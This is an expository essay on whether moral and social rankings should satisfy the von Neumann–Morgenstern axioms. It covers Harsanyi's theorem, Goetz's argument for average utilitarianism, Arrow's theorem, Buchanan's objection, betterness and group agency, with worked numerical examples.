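Harsanyi's conclusion still holds approximately if a government sometimes departs slightly from unanimous preferences, as Nascimento (2026) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*. Let ε be a small positive number, and suppose that whenever everyone finds x at least as good as y, the social utility of x is at most ε below that of y. Then some weighted sum of individual utilities with no negative weights, plus a constant, is always within ε/2 of social utility. The converse also holds.

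Consider three outcomes that the ministry values at 0, 0.9 and 1. Ada wants the first outcome and Ben wants to avoid it, but neither cares which of the other two occurs. The ministry values the third slightly more than the second, perhaps because it saves the chapel, so it violates Pareto indifference by 0.1. Let Ben's utility be 0 for the first outcome and 1 for the others. If we multiply it by 0.9 and add 0.05, we get 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, each of which differs from the ministry's value by 0.05. If the ministry instead valued the outcomes at 0, 0 and 1, the violation would be as large as its whole scale and the result would be uninformative.

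Alternatively, the ministry might have to follow a unanimous preference only when each person's gain exceeds some threshold. With finitely many outcomes, social utility is again close to a weighted sum, but the permitted error depends on the thresholds multiplied by the weights. The size of the error therefore can't be determined without comparisons between people, which the theorem does not supply.

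Approximation also weakens the protection that the strict Pareto principle gives to individuals. A ranking that copies Ada's preferences and ignores Ben's violates the strict principle whenever Ben alone would gain, but it satisfies Nascimento's approximate version for every ε above zero. With finitely many outcomes, a weighted sum can give Ben a positive weight so small that it hardly changes any of the numbers, so a ranking that ignores him can come arbitrarily close to a utilitarian sum with positive weights.

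Nascimento relaxes only the Pareto principle and keeps the VNM axioms exact for the individuals and for the social ranking. Relaxing independence as well gives a weaker result. According to Nascimento, *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020) shows that a smooth enough social ranking can violate both independence and the Pareto principle and still resemble a utilitarian one when the prospects it compares differ only slightly.

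## Averaging over people and averaging over possible outcomes

Harsanyi imposed the VNM axioms on lotteries and needed the Pareto principle to reach a conclusion about people. A shorter route would apply the axioms to populations directly. Phil Goetz (2009), in *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that anyone who accepts expected utility theory is probably committed to doing so. The result would be average utilitarianism, the view that the better of two populations is the one with the higher average welfare. The argument runs as follows:

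1. A function u gives the utility of each outcome for a person. It already reflects everything that person cares about, including diminishing returns.
2. By the VNM theorem, a rational person ranks lotteries by the expected value of u.
3. Such a person is therefore indifferent to how utility is spread among possible futures. An even chance of 10 or 0 is exactly as good as a certain 5.
4. A social function combines the utilities of many people in much the same way as expected utility combines one person's possible futures.
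5. Choosing how to combine them is the same type of ethical decision in both cases, so the axioms are reasonable in both cases or in neither.
6. If they are reasonable, the social function is the average of people's utilities. If they are not, we should stop defining rationality as maximising expected utility.

Goetz found the first option shocking, because average utilitarianism gives equality no value in itself.

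The indifference in step 3 is less surprising than it looks, because it follows from how a VNM scale is built. It does not settle how much welfare each number represents. Whether the same is true of the conclusion about people depends on what the theorem implies when populations replace its lotteries.

### The axioms restated for populations

Let X, Y and Z now stand for populations, each described only by the share of its people at each welfare level. A 30 per cent probability of level 10 becomes 30 per cent of people at level 10. The expression pX + (1 − p)Y now stands for a merger of X and Y in which people from X make up a share p of the total. The VNM axioms become these:

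- Completeness and transitivity: as before, but for comparisons between populations.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is still better than Y after merging with a small enough share of people from Z, and Z is still worse than Y after merging with a small enough share of people from X.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, then merging each with the same population Z in the same proportion leaves X's merger better than Y's.

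Continuity now rules out absolute priority for the worst-off. A rule that ranks populations only by their lowest welfare level puts a population with everyone at 1 above one with a single person in a billion at 0 and everyone else at 10.

A ranking satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function f of welfare such that

X ≽ Y if and only if the average of f(w) in X is at least as great as the average of f(w) in Y,

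where w is a person's welfare. The mathematical half of Goetz's analogy is therefore sound. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2014), in *Average Utility Maximization*, prove a result of this kind for sequences of variable length, and they apply it both to expected utility and to the welfare of populations of different sizes.

The theorem does not specify f. We can find its values by setting f(10) = 1 and f(0) = 0. Then f(5) is the share of people who would have to be at 10, with everyone else at 0, for the population to be exactly as good as one with everyone at 5. For an average utilitarian, that share is half. Someone who puts it at 71 per cent satisfies the axioms equally well, and their f is close to the square root of welfare, up to a scale factor.

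If f(w) = √w, two people at 5 score 2.24 on average, while one at 10 and one at 0 score 1.58. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use this comparison to show that a concave function, one that rises ever more slowly, leads to prioritarianism, as cube roots did under Harsanyi's premises. So even if we grant every step up to the last, the axioms support a family of views that includes both average utilitarianism and prioritarianism, one of its main rivals. They would also allow f(w) = w², which favours giving more to those who already have the most.

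Several participants in the thread made this point. Goetz replied that u was already the person's utility, which accounted for diminishing returns, so transforming it again was irrelevant. But Sen's objection to Harsanyi also applies to this reply. If "utility" means whatever quantity the social ranking averages, then a prioritarian averages utility too. If it means welfare, the axioms do not show that we should average it.

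### Populations of different sizes

The "average" in Goetz's conclusion comes from describing populations by shares, not from the four axioms. Describing them this way makes ten people at level 10 exactly as good as ten thousand people at level 10. Probabilities always add up to 1, so nothing in a lottery corresponds to the size of a population. Ranking equally large populations by average or by total gives the same order. When populations differ in size, the analogy with lotteries gives no reason to prefer either ranking.

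Average utilitarianism ranks one person at welfare 11 above a million people at 10. It can also favour adding people who do nothing but suffer. If ten people are in agony, adding ninety more in slightly less pain raises the average. A participant in the thread called this absurd. Another replied that the average person is better off in the larger population, which is true, although the original ten suffer as much as before.

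*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* ranks populations as an individual would rank equal chances of being anyone in them, counting possible people who never exist. If the individual ranks gambles by expected welfare, the choice between total and average utilitarianism depends on how to value a chance of nonexistence, which the VNM axioms do not determine. Suppose there are ten possible people. If only one exists, at welfare level 11, the corresponding gamble is a one-in-ten chance of 11 and a nine-in-ten chance of not existing. If all ten exist at level 10, the gamble is a certain 10. Counting nonexistence as level 0 gives the gambles values of 1.1 and 10, which are the populations' total welfare divided by ten, so the ranking matches total utilitarianism. Counting only expected welfare if one exists gives values of 11 and 10, which are the populations' average welfare, so the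 ranking matches average utilitarianism.

### Adding the same people to two populations

In the thread, Wei Dai objected that independence, one of the four axioms, is no longer obvious when it is applied to people. It then means that adding the same group to two populations cannot reverse their ranking. Anyone who cares about how welfare is distributed across a population may deny this.

A ranking might prefer whichever population has the smaller gap between its best-off and worst-off members. It would place {5, 5} above {8, 10}, because the gaps are 0 and 2. Adding one person at 9 to each population gives {5, 5, 9} and {8, 9, 10}, with gaps of 4 and 2, so the order reverses.

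This ranking is easy to dismiss, since both people are better off in {8, 10}, but a more reasonable one has the same feature and never ranks a population lower because someone in it is better off. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* includes it as an example. For four people, it gives a weight of 7/16 to the worst-off, 5/16 to the next, then 3/16, and 1/16 to the best-off.

| Welfare of the four people | Score |
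|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16/16 |
| 5, 0, 1, 1 | 13/16 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 4/16 |
| 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5/16 |

The last two people have 1 each in the first two rows and 0 each in the last two. It is better for the other two to have 1 each than for one to have 5 and the other 0 when the last two people have 1, but worse when they have 0. A concern for equality can explain this ranking. Everyone is equal in the first row, and one may think that worth a loss of total welfare. The last two rows are both unequal, so the one with the larger total can be better.

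Wei Dai's reading of independence is exact only when the two populations are the same size. Otherwise, adding the same people to both changes their proportions by different amounts, and average utilitarianism can reverse its ranking. For example, one person with welfare 10 has a higher average than nine people with welfare 9, but adding one person with welfare 0 to each population makes the averages 5 and 8.1. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, because average utilitarianism makes the value of having a child today depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* traces the objection to McMahan in 1981. Total utilitarianism does not have this problem, since adding the same people changes both totals by the same amount. So if adding unaffected people must never change the ranking, whatever the population sizes, Goetz's conclusion is false.

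Another participant, gjm, agreed with Wei Dai and suggested that independence also assumes the controversial part of the conclusion in the original theorem, because it is not obviously irrational to want less variation in one's possible outcomes. However, a concave utility function lets a person avoid variation in money or welfare without violating any axiom. Independence excludes patterns like the one in the table. If the rows are read as lotteries for one person, with each entry having a probability of one quarter, the first two rows and the last two rows form a version of Allais's choices.

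Goetz thought both comments were right and that they sharpened the dilemma: "Either become an average utilitarian; or stop defining rationality as expectation maximization." The comments do not support this dilemma, because someone can accept independence for lotteries and reject it for populations, unless there is an argument that the two must go together.

### One balloon a day

Goetz illustrated the dilemma with an example in which you have one balloon to give away each day and two friends, Betty and Veronica. Both like balloons, but Veronica likes them a little more. They live in a nursing home and never remember who got the last balloon, so neither can feel slighted. Independence implies that it is better to give Veronica the balloon every time, though you might be tempted to give it to her with probability 0.8 and to Betty with probability 0.2.

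For a single day this is correct, provided that giving the balloon to Veronica is the better outcome. If she gets 1.1 units of enjoyment and Betty gets 1, the lottery has an expected value of 1.08, less than the 1.1 from simply giving it to Veronica. (Someone who thinks that Betty is owed a chance will object even here, as Diamond did.)

For a policy covering many days, however, the outcome is the whole history of who got which balloons. One participant replied that a utility function can take the whole history as its input and give a low value to any in which Veronica gets everything. For example, suppose the value of a 100-day history is the square root of Veronica's total enjoyment plus the square root of Betty's. Giving Veronica every balloon scores 10.49, while giving her 52 and Betty 48 scores 14.49, the highest possible score. The giver would have to keep count of the balloons, but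 would satisfy every VNM axiom. The restated axioms hold too, because the two people's terms are added. The example therefore gives a reason not to add up enjoyment itself, but no reason to stop maximising expected utility.

Another reply changed the example from balloons to food. If Veronica would otherwise go hungry, while Betty has a secure but bland diet, most people are content for Veronica to get the food every day. The food brings Veronica closer to Betty's level, whereas the balloons leave Betty further and further behind someone who started level with her. People seem to be troubled by this growing gap, not by the fact that one person always receives the balloons. A prioritarian can accept both verdicts.

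### One real future and many real people

A participant in the thread pointed out a distinction Goetz had left out, that only one of a person's possible futures turns out to be real, whereas all the people in a population are real. Goetz answered, "I'm looking at that distinction and un-making it," and said the analogy was clearer on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. Others replied that the probabilities in expected utility theory usually express a person's ignorance. If Ada does not know whether an old injury will heal, it does not follow that some of her future selves recover and others do not.

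If Ada alone faces an even chance of 10 or 0, it may turn out that nobody has 0, whereas if Ada has 10 and Ben has 0, someone certainly has 0 while someone else has 10. This difference does not prove that the two cases need different rules, but it shows that the similarity between their formulas is not an argument for using the same rule.

There is a proper argument for it in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*. For two patients it has three steps:

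1. Giving Ada 10 and Ben 0 is as good as tossing a coin to decide which of them gets the 10, because it does not matter who is who.
2. That toss is as good as one in which both get 10 or both get 0, because each patient's prospects are the same, as in the comparison of tosses behind Harsanyi's theorem.
3. When everyone shares the same fate, the social ranking agrees with the individual ranking of the gamble. So the shared toss is better than 5 for each if and only if, for one person, an even chance of 10 or 0 is better than a certain 5.

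It follows that a distribution of welfare among people ranks exactly as the corresponding gamble ranks for one person. This turns Goetz's analogy into a theorem. Under its premises, independence holds for one person's gambles if and only if separability holds among people. The theorem also corrects Goetz's conclusion, because the function f must be the same for people as for risk. Someone who thinks a certain 5 is better than a gamble on 10 or 0 must favour equality to the same degree. Average utilitarianism follows only for those who are neutral about risks to welfare.

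Anyone who thinks it matters that all the people are real should reject the second step, because only one of the two tosses is certain to leave the patients unequal. The underlying disagreement is therefore about whether anything matters besides each person's own prospects.

### The separateness of persons

John Rawls had made a related objection to utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person may sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the person who suffers the pain also gets the benefit. Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this way of choosing to a whole society, as if its members were one person, and so ignore the separateness of persons. If Ben goes without medicine so that Ada can have the full course, her recovery does not make up for his illness. Goetz reasons by analogy from one person's futures to many people, which is the step Rawls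 criticised.

Yet Rawls also asked how someone would choose principles without knowing their own place in society. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) contrasts his use of this thought experiment with Harsanyi's. Harsanyi supposed that people would assign equal probability to every position and maximise expected utility, while Rawls wanted a social contract to determine how to combine people's interests. Rawls did not let the parties use probabilities, and had them protect the worst position. But one person's attitude to risk can lead to the same rule. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, an individual who judges every gamble by its worst result generates a social ranking of distributions by their worst-off member. So treating a distribution as one person's gamble does not by itself lead to utilitarianism.

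A utilitarian can also do without the single chooser. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain a theorem, first proved by the economist Marcus Fleming, that starts from three separate people and uses no probabilities. We take a small gain for Ada as the unit. We then find the gain for Ben that matters exactly as much, then the next such gain for him, and so on, and do the same for Cleo. We use Ben's first unit to measure Ada's further gains. By separability, none of these exchange rates depends on how well off the third person is, so we can move units from one person to another without making the outcome better or worse. To compare two outcomes, we move all the units in each to Ada, and the outcome with more units is better. Given some technical conditions, this yields a sum with one term for each person.

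Rawls's supporters may object that moving all the units to Ada shows the very indifference to who benefits that they complain of. The utilitarian can reply that the units measure how much each gain matters morally, and need not be equal amounts of welfare. If gains to the badly off matter more, Ada will need a lot of extra welfare to match what Ben loses. Other views also leave losses uncompensated. A ministry that prefers (1, 1) to (100, 0) leaves Ada 99 worse off so that Ben can have 1, and nothing makes up for her loss. Any rule that settles such conflicts will disappoint someone, so critics of utilitarianism need to say why Ben's claim should count for more. If the reason is that he would be worse off, a concave f already takes that into account.

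No choice of f lets the comparison between Ada and Ben depend on Cleo, who has nothing at stake. On this point, the utilitarian can claim to take individuals more seriously than the egalitarian does. Fleming thought separability had the advantage of letting us disregard our ignorance of people we cannot affect, and he gave Martians and the distant future as examples. An egalitarian will answer that Cleo's level helps determine whether Ben has a complaint.

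## Whether a society or a moral theory can have preferences

The VNM axioms are conditions on preferences, and a preference normally belongs to someone. If Ada prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, we can ask her to reconsider, because she makes the choices and bears their consequences. A social ranking has no obvious owner, and neither does the ranking in a moral theory, since a theory is a set of statements and doesn't make choices. The case for each axiom therefore depends on whether the ranking belongs to the society itself, to a person who makes moral judgements on everyone's behalf, to an organised group that acts as one agent, or to nobody.

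### Majority cycles and Buchanan's objection

In 1951 Arrow required any method of combining people's rankings to produce a complete and transitive social ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out his four other conditions in their now standard form. The method must work for any combination of individual rankings. If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the social ranking must agree. The social ranking of any two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two. Nobody may be a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. With more than two options, no method meets all five conditions. Economists call the condition about pairs of options "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it is unrelated to VNM independence.

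Majority voting fails because it does not always give a transitive ranking. Suppose three people rank the ministry's policies as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Vaccine | Quarantine | Travel ban |
| Ben | Quarantine | Travel ban | Vaccine |
| Cleo | Travel ban | Vaccine | Quarantine |

Ada and Cleo prefer the vaccine to the quarantine. Ada and Ben prefer the quarantine to the travel ban. Ben and Cleo prefer the travel ban to the vaccine. Each person's ranking is transitive, but the majority's is cyclic. Whichever policy the ministry adopts, two of the three people prefer the same alternative to it.

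Arrow first defended his requirement by saying that a social ranking should "reflect rational choice-making". The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that this attributes to a group a property that only individuals have. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, quotes the central passage, which poses a dilemma. If only individuals have ends and values, then "A social value scale simply does not exist", and nobody can ask whether it is rational. If society is instead an independent entity with its own values, we may test its rationality only against those values. This second option does not help Arrow either, because it gives no reason why society's values should depend on the citizens' rankings.

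On the individualist view, the cycle consists of three separate facts about which two people agree. It is no more irrational than a football league in which each of three teams has beaten one of the others. Buchanan and Gordon Tullock took this position in *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, which Econlib has published online, they describe group decisions as the results of combining separate individual choices under an agreed rule. They see no reason to expect these results to be orderly, or to think that order would be desirable. A cycle may even have an advantage, since a majority can always replace the current policy with one it prefers, so nobody's favourite is permanently ruled out.

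Buchanan later argued that societies do not choose outcomes at all. In *Individual Rights, Emergent Social States, and Behavioral Feasibility* (1995), he points out that people keep control over at least some of their own behaviour, so social states emerge from many choices and nobody selects them. A group can choose only rules or assignments of rights. The ministry, for example, can order a quarantine but cannot choose the outcome in which everyone obeys it. This is a fair criticism of theories in which a planner chooses outcomes directly. But the ministry still has to compare rules, and a rule with several possible results is much like a lottery, so it still needs a ranking of prospects.

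### How much Arrow's reply supports

In the second edition of his book, Arrow answered Buchanan by giving a different reason for transitivity. He argued that a collective ordering secures "the independence of the final choice from the path to it". Suppose a group with the rankings in the table votes on two policies and then votes between the winner and the third. If the first vote is between the vaccine and the quarantine, the vaccine wins and then loses to the travel ban. If it is between the quarantine and the travel ban, the quarantine wins and then loses to the vaccine. If it is between the travel ban and the vaccine, the travel ban wins and then loses to the quarantine. The policy left out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who wants the travel ban can get it by scheduling it last.

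According to this reply, the cycle is a fault in the procedure because the result depends on something that none of the voters considers relevant. The argument does not assume that society has a mind. Buchanan could agree that this is a fault and still doubt that transitivity is the remedy. For example, the group could draw the order of votes at random, which would give each policy an equal chance and prevent the chair from deciding the result.

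Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, made precise the idea of path independence, which Arrow had not developed. A group divides the options into smaller sets, chooses from each, and then chooses again from the winners, including all that tied. Its choice is path independent if the division does not affect the final result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is weaker than full transitivity because it requires "better than" to be transitive but not "equally good".

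Suppose Ada and Ben rank one policy above another only if they both prefer it, and otherwise call the two a tie. Ada's order is vaccine, travel ban, quarantine, while Ben's is quarantine, vaccine, travel ban. Both prefer the vaccine to the travel ban, but they disagree about how the quarantine compares with either. Transitivity therefore fails, because the vaccine and the travel ban each tie with the quarantine but not with each other. Ada and Ben can still choose in stages, by splitting the options into groups, dropping any option that ranks below another in its group, and then comparing the remaining options in the same way. However they split the options, they end up with the vaccine and the quarantine.

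The result changes if they must break ties as they go. A coin toss might eliminate the vaccine in favour of the quarantine, and a second toss might then eliminate the quarantine in favour of the travel ban, even though they both prefer the vaccine to the travel ban. If they had compared the vaccine with the travel ban first, the travel ban could not have won. So a group that must break ties as it goes has a reason to want full transitivity.

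Allowing intransitive ties does little to escape Arrow's theorem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if we keep the other conditions, the only methods left are oligarchies, in which some set of people can impose any strict preference they all share and each of them can veto any strict preference of the others. The rule that Ada and Ben used is the special case in which this set includes everyone. Economists also tried dropping the social ranking and imposing consistency conditions, such as path independence, directly on the group's choices. According to Suzumura, this work largely confirmed that Arrow's impossibility is robust. A group that wants its choices not to depend on the agenda faces much the same problem, even if Buchanan is right that society has no values of its own.

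The other VNM axioms get far less from Arrow's reply:

- Completeness: a group may regard a literacy programme and a programme that extends lives as incomparable and be willing to choose any option that no other option beats. It will then accept the same options as if it had called the two programmes equally good, so the agenda gives it no reason to complete its ranking.
- Continuity: a ministry that puts avoiding a nationwide epidemic before everything else can still have a complete and transitive ranking, so the order of votes does not affect its choice.
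- Independence: the same is true of a ministry that ranks lotteries by their worst possible outcome, although it violates independence.

Independence becomes relevant only if the path to a choice includes chance events. A committee with the preferences that Allais described takes the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the 33 tickets in the second. In either case, it could postpone its vote until it learns whether the winning ticket is among the 66 that make no difference. If the winning ticket is not among them, both cases become a choice between a certain $2,400 and a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. If the committee looks only at what is still possible, it will choose the same option both times, so waiting changes its decision in one of the two cases.

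This is a natural extension of Arrow's idea, but it also assumes that the timing of a vote should matter as little as the order of the options. A committee could reject that assumption, vote once at the start and treat the result as binding.

### A person who judges for everyone

Buchanan did not deny that individuals can rank social states. With Tullock, he also described a social scientist who sets goals for a group and calls collective action rational if it serves those goals. They thought this approach had limited value because it leaves little room for people who want different things from politics. But it gives the axioms someone to apply to, and it is probably the best way to understand Harsanyi's social ranking.

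The economist Prasanta Pattanaik proposed separating three kinds of preference that are easily confused in Harsanyi's early work. A person's private preferences are their personal ones, and their ethical preferences are their ranking when they take other people into account. Social preferences are those of the society as a whole. Kaneko and Nzitat (2007), in *A Critical Consideration of Harsanyi’s Preference Utilitarianism*, read Harsanyi's early papers as supposing that everyone would arrive at the same ethical ranking, which could also serve as the social one. Harsanyi conceded, however, that actual observers might choose different weights. In later papers he accepted Pattanaik's distinction and seems to have presented his theorem as an account only of ethical preferences.

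Kaneko and Nzitat build a two-step model. In the first step, each person forms an ethical ranking based on their beliefs about other people's private preferences. These beliefs may be false, and a person may ignore strangers. In the second step, an impartial outside observer combines the ethical rankings into a social ranking. If every ranking satisfies the VNM axioms and both steps respect Pareto indifference, each step produces a weighted sum.

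The double step can have the odd result that a person counts for less because fewer people know her. Suppose Ada and Ben each give a weight of 1 to themselves and to each other but have never heard of Cleo, who gives a weight of 1 to all three. If the observer adds up the three ethical rankings, and everyone's beliefs about the others' preferences are correct, Ada and Ben each have a total weight of 3 while Cleo has a weight of 1. An observer who started from private preferences could avoid this, but would then overrule the moral judgements that people actually make.

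Having an observer does not remove the original problem either. A single observer can escape Arrow's theorem by comparing one person's gains with another's, which the theorem does not allow. Suzumura calls this legitimate for someone judging social welfare, but says that a group making a collective decision cannot do it. He adds that even judgements about social welfare may conflict if several observers compare people differently. If the rankings in the table were the ethical preferences of Ada, Ben and Cleo, majority voting would produce the same cycle.

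Kaneko and Nzitat think the axioms may be unproblematic for private and ethical preferences, since both belong to individuals. They have doubts about social preferences because of Diamond's objection that tossing a coin can be fairer than simply choosing who benefits. But someone forming an ethical ranking can care about fairness as much as any society can, so if Diamond's objection succeeds, it applies to ethical preferences too.

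There is a more general argument in Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*. They describe a "principle of coherence", according to which we accept principles of rationality once and for all and must therefore apply them to collective evaluations as well as to our own. They think the principle has more force if the social ranking belongs to an observer than if it is the passive result of combining other people's rankings. (Harsanyi went further and held moral judgements to a higher standard than private ones.)

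But not all of a rational person's rankings need to be complete. Ada may rank flats by their views without being able to compare a view of the sea with a view of a park. This is harmless as long as she chooses a flat by an overall ranking that also takes account of the rent. Her ethical ranking may likewise be only one of the things she considers when she weighs other people's interests against her own. But if she is a minister who must set her private interests aside, she chooses by her ethical ranking, and whatever reasons she has to satisfy the axioms in private life apply to it too.

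### Betterness as a relation that belongs to no one

John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) treats the axioms as a description of the structure of goodness, and in particular of betterness, the relation of one thing being better than another. On this view, it can be better for a disease to disappear than to persist whether or not anyone prefers it. A moral theory's ranking is a set of claims about betterness. If betterness satisfies the independence axiom, a theory that violates the axiom is mistaken, but this doesn't imply that anyone is irrational.

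Buchanan's objection does not apply here, since nobody is attributing a mind to society. But some of the usual arguments for the axioms do not apply either. They rely on the risk that an agent could be exploited through trades or that a vote could be manipulated through its agenda, and betterness involves neither trades nor votes. Transitivity may follow from the meaning of "better than", as it seems to for "higher than". Independence is harder to defend, because it concerns mixtures of lotteries, which the grammar of comparatives does not cover.

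One argument for the independence axiom starts from the fact that only one possible outcome will actually occur. Suppose X is better than Y, and we must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives X on heads and Z on tails, and the second gives Y on heads and Z on tails. Our choice makes no difference if the coin lands tails, and we are better off with the first toss if it lands heads. Since X and Z never occur together, Z cannot make X less valuable. For example, mustard may improve a sausage but spoil a meal that also has ice cream on the plate. Whether mustard improves today's sausage does not depend on the ice cream we would have eaten if the sausages had run out.

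This argument assumes that the goodness of a lottery comes entirely from the goodness of its possible outcomes. An opponent can reply that some values belong to the lottery as a whole. A guarantee that nobody will die is a feature of all the possible outcomes together, and so is the fairness of a coin toss between two patients. Broome responds by describing outcomes more fully, so that "Ben goes without after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ben goes without because the ministry favoured Ada". This preserves independence, but the axiom then rules out less, because almost any apparent violation might disappear if the outcomes are described in enough detail.

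In this respect, the independence axiom is easier to defend for betterness than for an individual's preferences. A person may say that how much she worries about the worst case is up to her, but betterness has no temperament that could explain such a worry. Once we count anxiety, disappointment and unfairness as parts of the outcomes, it is hard to say whom the remaining spread of possibilities would be bad for.

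However, a ranking of lotteries may not be as independent of people as a ranking of outcomes. If the virus turns out to be stable, the vaccine was in fact the better policy. Someone who says that the quarantine was still the better prospect must mean that it was better relative to certain probabilities. Unless these are physical chances, they reflect some body of evidence, and we have to ask whose.

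Another argument starts from the premise that, when their own interests are not at stake, people ought to prefer whatever is better. If betterness violated independence, anyone who preferred exactly as they ought to would violate it as well. So if violating independence is irrational, morality would require people to be irrational, which seems absurd. The conclusion follows if we accept the premises, but the argument provides no new support for independence, because the premise that violating it is irrational rests on the case for independence in individual choice. Anyone who finds the common choices in Allais's example reasonable will reject that premise.

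It also does not support completeness, because for some pairs of outcomes people may be free to prefer either one. Any two mountains can be compared by height, but perhaps not by beauty, and betterness could resemble either relation. Continuity is equally uncertain, since the idea of betterness allows for a good so important that no chance of lesser goods could make up for any risk of losing it.

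### Groups that act as one agent

Buchanan's dilemma leaves out an intermediate possibility. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups, such as firms and courts, are agents. They form views and aims through their procedures and act on them, although they consist of nothing but their members and the way those members are organised. Taking a majority vote on each question is not enough to create such an agent. Suppose a committee will license a vaccine if and only if it is both safe and effective:

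| | Safe? | Effective? | License it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority's are not. If earlier votes are binding, the order matters again. A committee that votes first on safety and effectiveness must grant the licence, while one that votes first on safety and the licence must conclude that the vaccine is not effective. The committee can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on safety and effectiveness and deducing the licence decision from those votes, but it will then grant a licence that two of its three members oppose. The decision is the committee's own in the sense that we cannot infer it from what most members think about the licence.

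Economists routinely treat households, firms and governments as single rational agents. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, asks whether a group can be rational by the standards economists apply to individuals. He distinguishes static rationality, which requires a group to rank acts by expected utility, from dynamic rationality, which also requires it to revise its probabilities correctly when it learns something.

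A group can have the first without the second. Suppose the ministry has two advisers and takes the average of their probabilities:

| | Virus stable | Slight mutation | Severe mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Adviser 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Ministry | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

As before, the vaccine has utility 1 if the virus is stable and 0 if it mutates, while the quarantine has utility 0.8 unless the mutation is severe. On Monday the ministry plans for a test that may rule out a severe mutation. If it does, the ministry's probability that the virus is stable should rise to 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.82, so the ministry plans to use the vaccine. On Friday the test does rule out a severe mutation. The advisers correctly revise their probabilities for a stable virus to about 0.89 and 0.5. The average is now 0.69, which is below 0.8, so the ministry abandons its plan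 and orders a quarantine, even though the test gave the result it had planned for.

According to Dietrich, such irrationality means that the group reverses its preferences, cannot carry out stable plans, and may accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss, so outsiders or even its own members can exploit it. He proves that a group can avoid these problems, but only by combining probabilities geometrically instead of taking a simple average. Even then, the group may reject an option that every member prefers, if they prefer it because of conflicting beliefs.

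These problems give a ministry or a firm practical reasons to be consistent, but the reasons depend on what the group is trying to do. An electorate that only wants to settle separate questions as they arise need not organise itself into a single agent, and may care more about following the majority each time than about whether the results are coherent. Coherence also does not make a group's aims good, since a criminal gang can carry out stable plans.

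Some people draw the more radical conclusion that decision theory and the aggregation of preferences should be kept wholly separate. They hold that decision theory concerns how one agent deals with uncertainty, that weighing different people's interests is a matter for moral philosophy, and that the two look like one subject mainly because both use the word "utility". This is a good reply to anyone who tries to derive a rule for distributing welfare from the VNM axioms alone. But the two cannot be completely separated. A ministry choosing between a vaccine and a quarantine has to rank lotteries and weigh people's interests in the same decision, and Harsanyi's theorem shows that how it does one restricts how it can do the other.

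### Which axioms suit which ranking

| Whose ranking | Completeness | Transitivity | Continuity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society's, given Arrow's reply | Little support | Plausible, with some doubt about ties | No support | Plausible only if the timing of votes should not matter |
| A person judging for everyone | Plausible if the person must choose by this ranking | Plausible | As plausible as in private choice | As plausible as in private choice |
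| Nobody's (betterness) | Doubtful | Plausible | Doubtful | Plausible if a lottery's goodness comes only from its outcomes |
| A group agent's | Plausible for the choices it faces | Plausible | No support | Plausible if it must carry out plans |

Continuity has the weakest support of the axioms. The case for it is no stronger for a society, an observer, a group agent or goodness itself than for an individual, so a moral theory with absolute priorities violates the axiom that is easiest to give up. Independence has better support, but a ministry's reasons to accept it do not apply to a moral theory, which has no plans to carry out or money to lose. The case for independence in a moral theory depends on whether the value of a lottery lies entirely in its possible outcomes, unless that case comes from the people who are supposed to follow the theory.

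## Arguments that moral rankings should satisfy the axioms

The axioms have their best support in individual choice, and most arguments for imposing them on morality try to extend that support to moral rankings. Harsanyi argued both that people who act for others must meet the standards of private choice and that a moral judgement is itself an unusual kind of private choice. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas later gave an argument that does not depend on who makes the choice. They derive the structure of a social ranking from a ranking of what is better for one person.

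### Responsibility for other people

Diamond and Sen held that the sure-thing principle might be right for an individual's choices without being right for society's. Harsanyi thought that this was the wrong way round. Harsanyi (1974), in *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, a working paper that he published the following year, asked in the subtitle whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", by which he meant rationality as the axioms define it. His argument against the exemption has two premises:

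1. A rational person's private choices satisfy the axioms.
2. Anyone who acts for other people, and above all for a whole society, must meet standards of rationality at least as high as those of private life.

It follows that a ranking used to choose for a society must satisfy the axioms too. The second premise is attractive because a minister who stakes public money on a whim fails the people who will bear the loss, while someone who does this with her own savings mostly harms herself and owes nobody an explanation. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, called the axioms "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions".

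Sen replied in 1976 and 1977 that this assumes what the standards are. We can agree that a minister should be at least as rational as a private citizen and still deny that rational policy must satisfy independence. A careful minister might toss a coin between two patients because simply picking one would be unfair. Public office also brings requirements that private life lacks. Ada may give a spare concert ticket to whichever friend she likes, but a ministry treats Ben badly if it gives the only course of medicine to Ada instead of him for no reason. If the higher standards include fairness, and fairness conflicts with independence, Harsanyi's second premise supports his critics' position.

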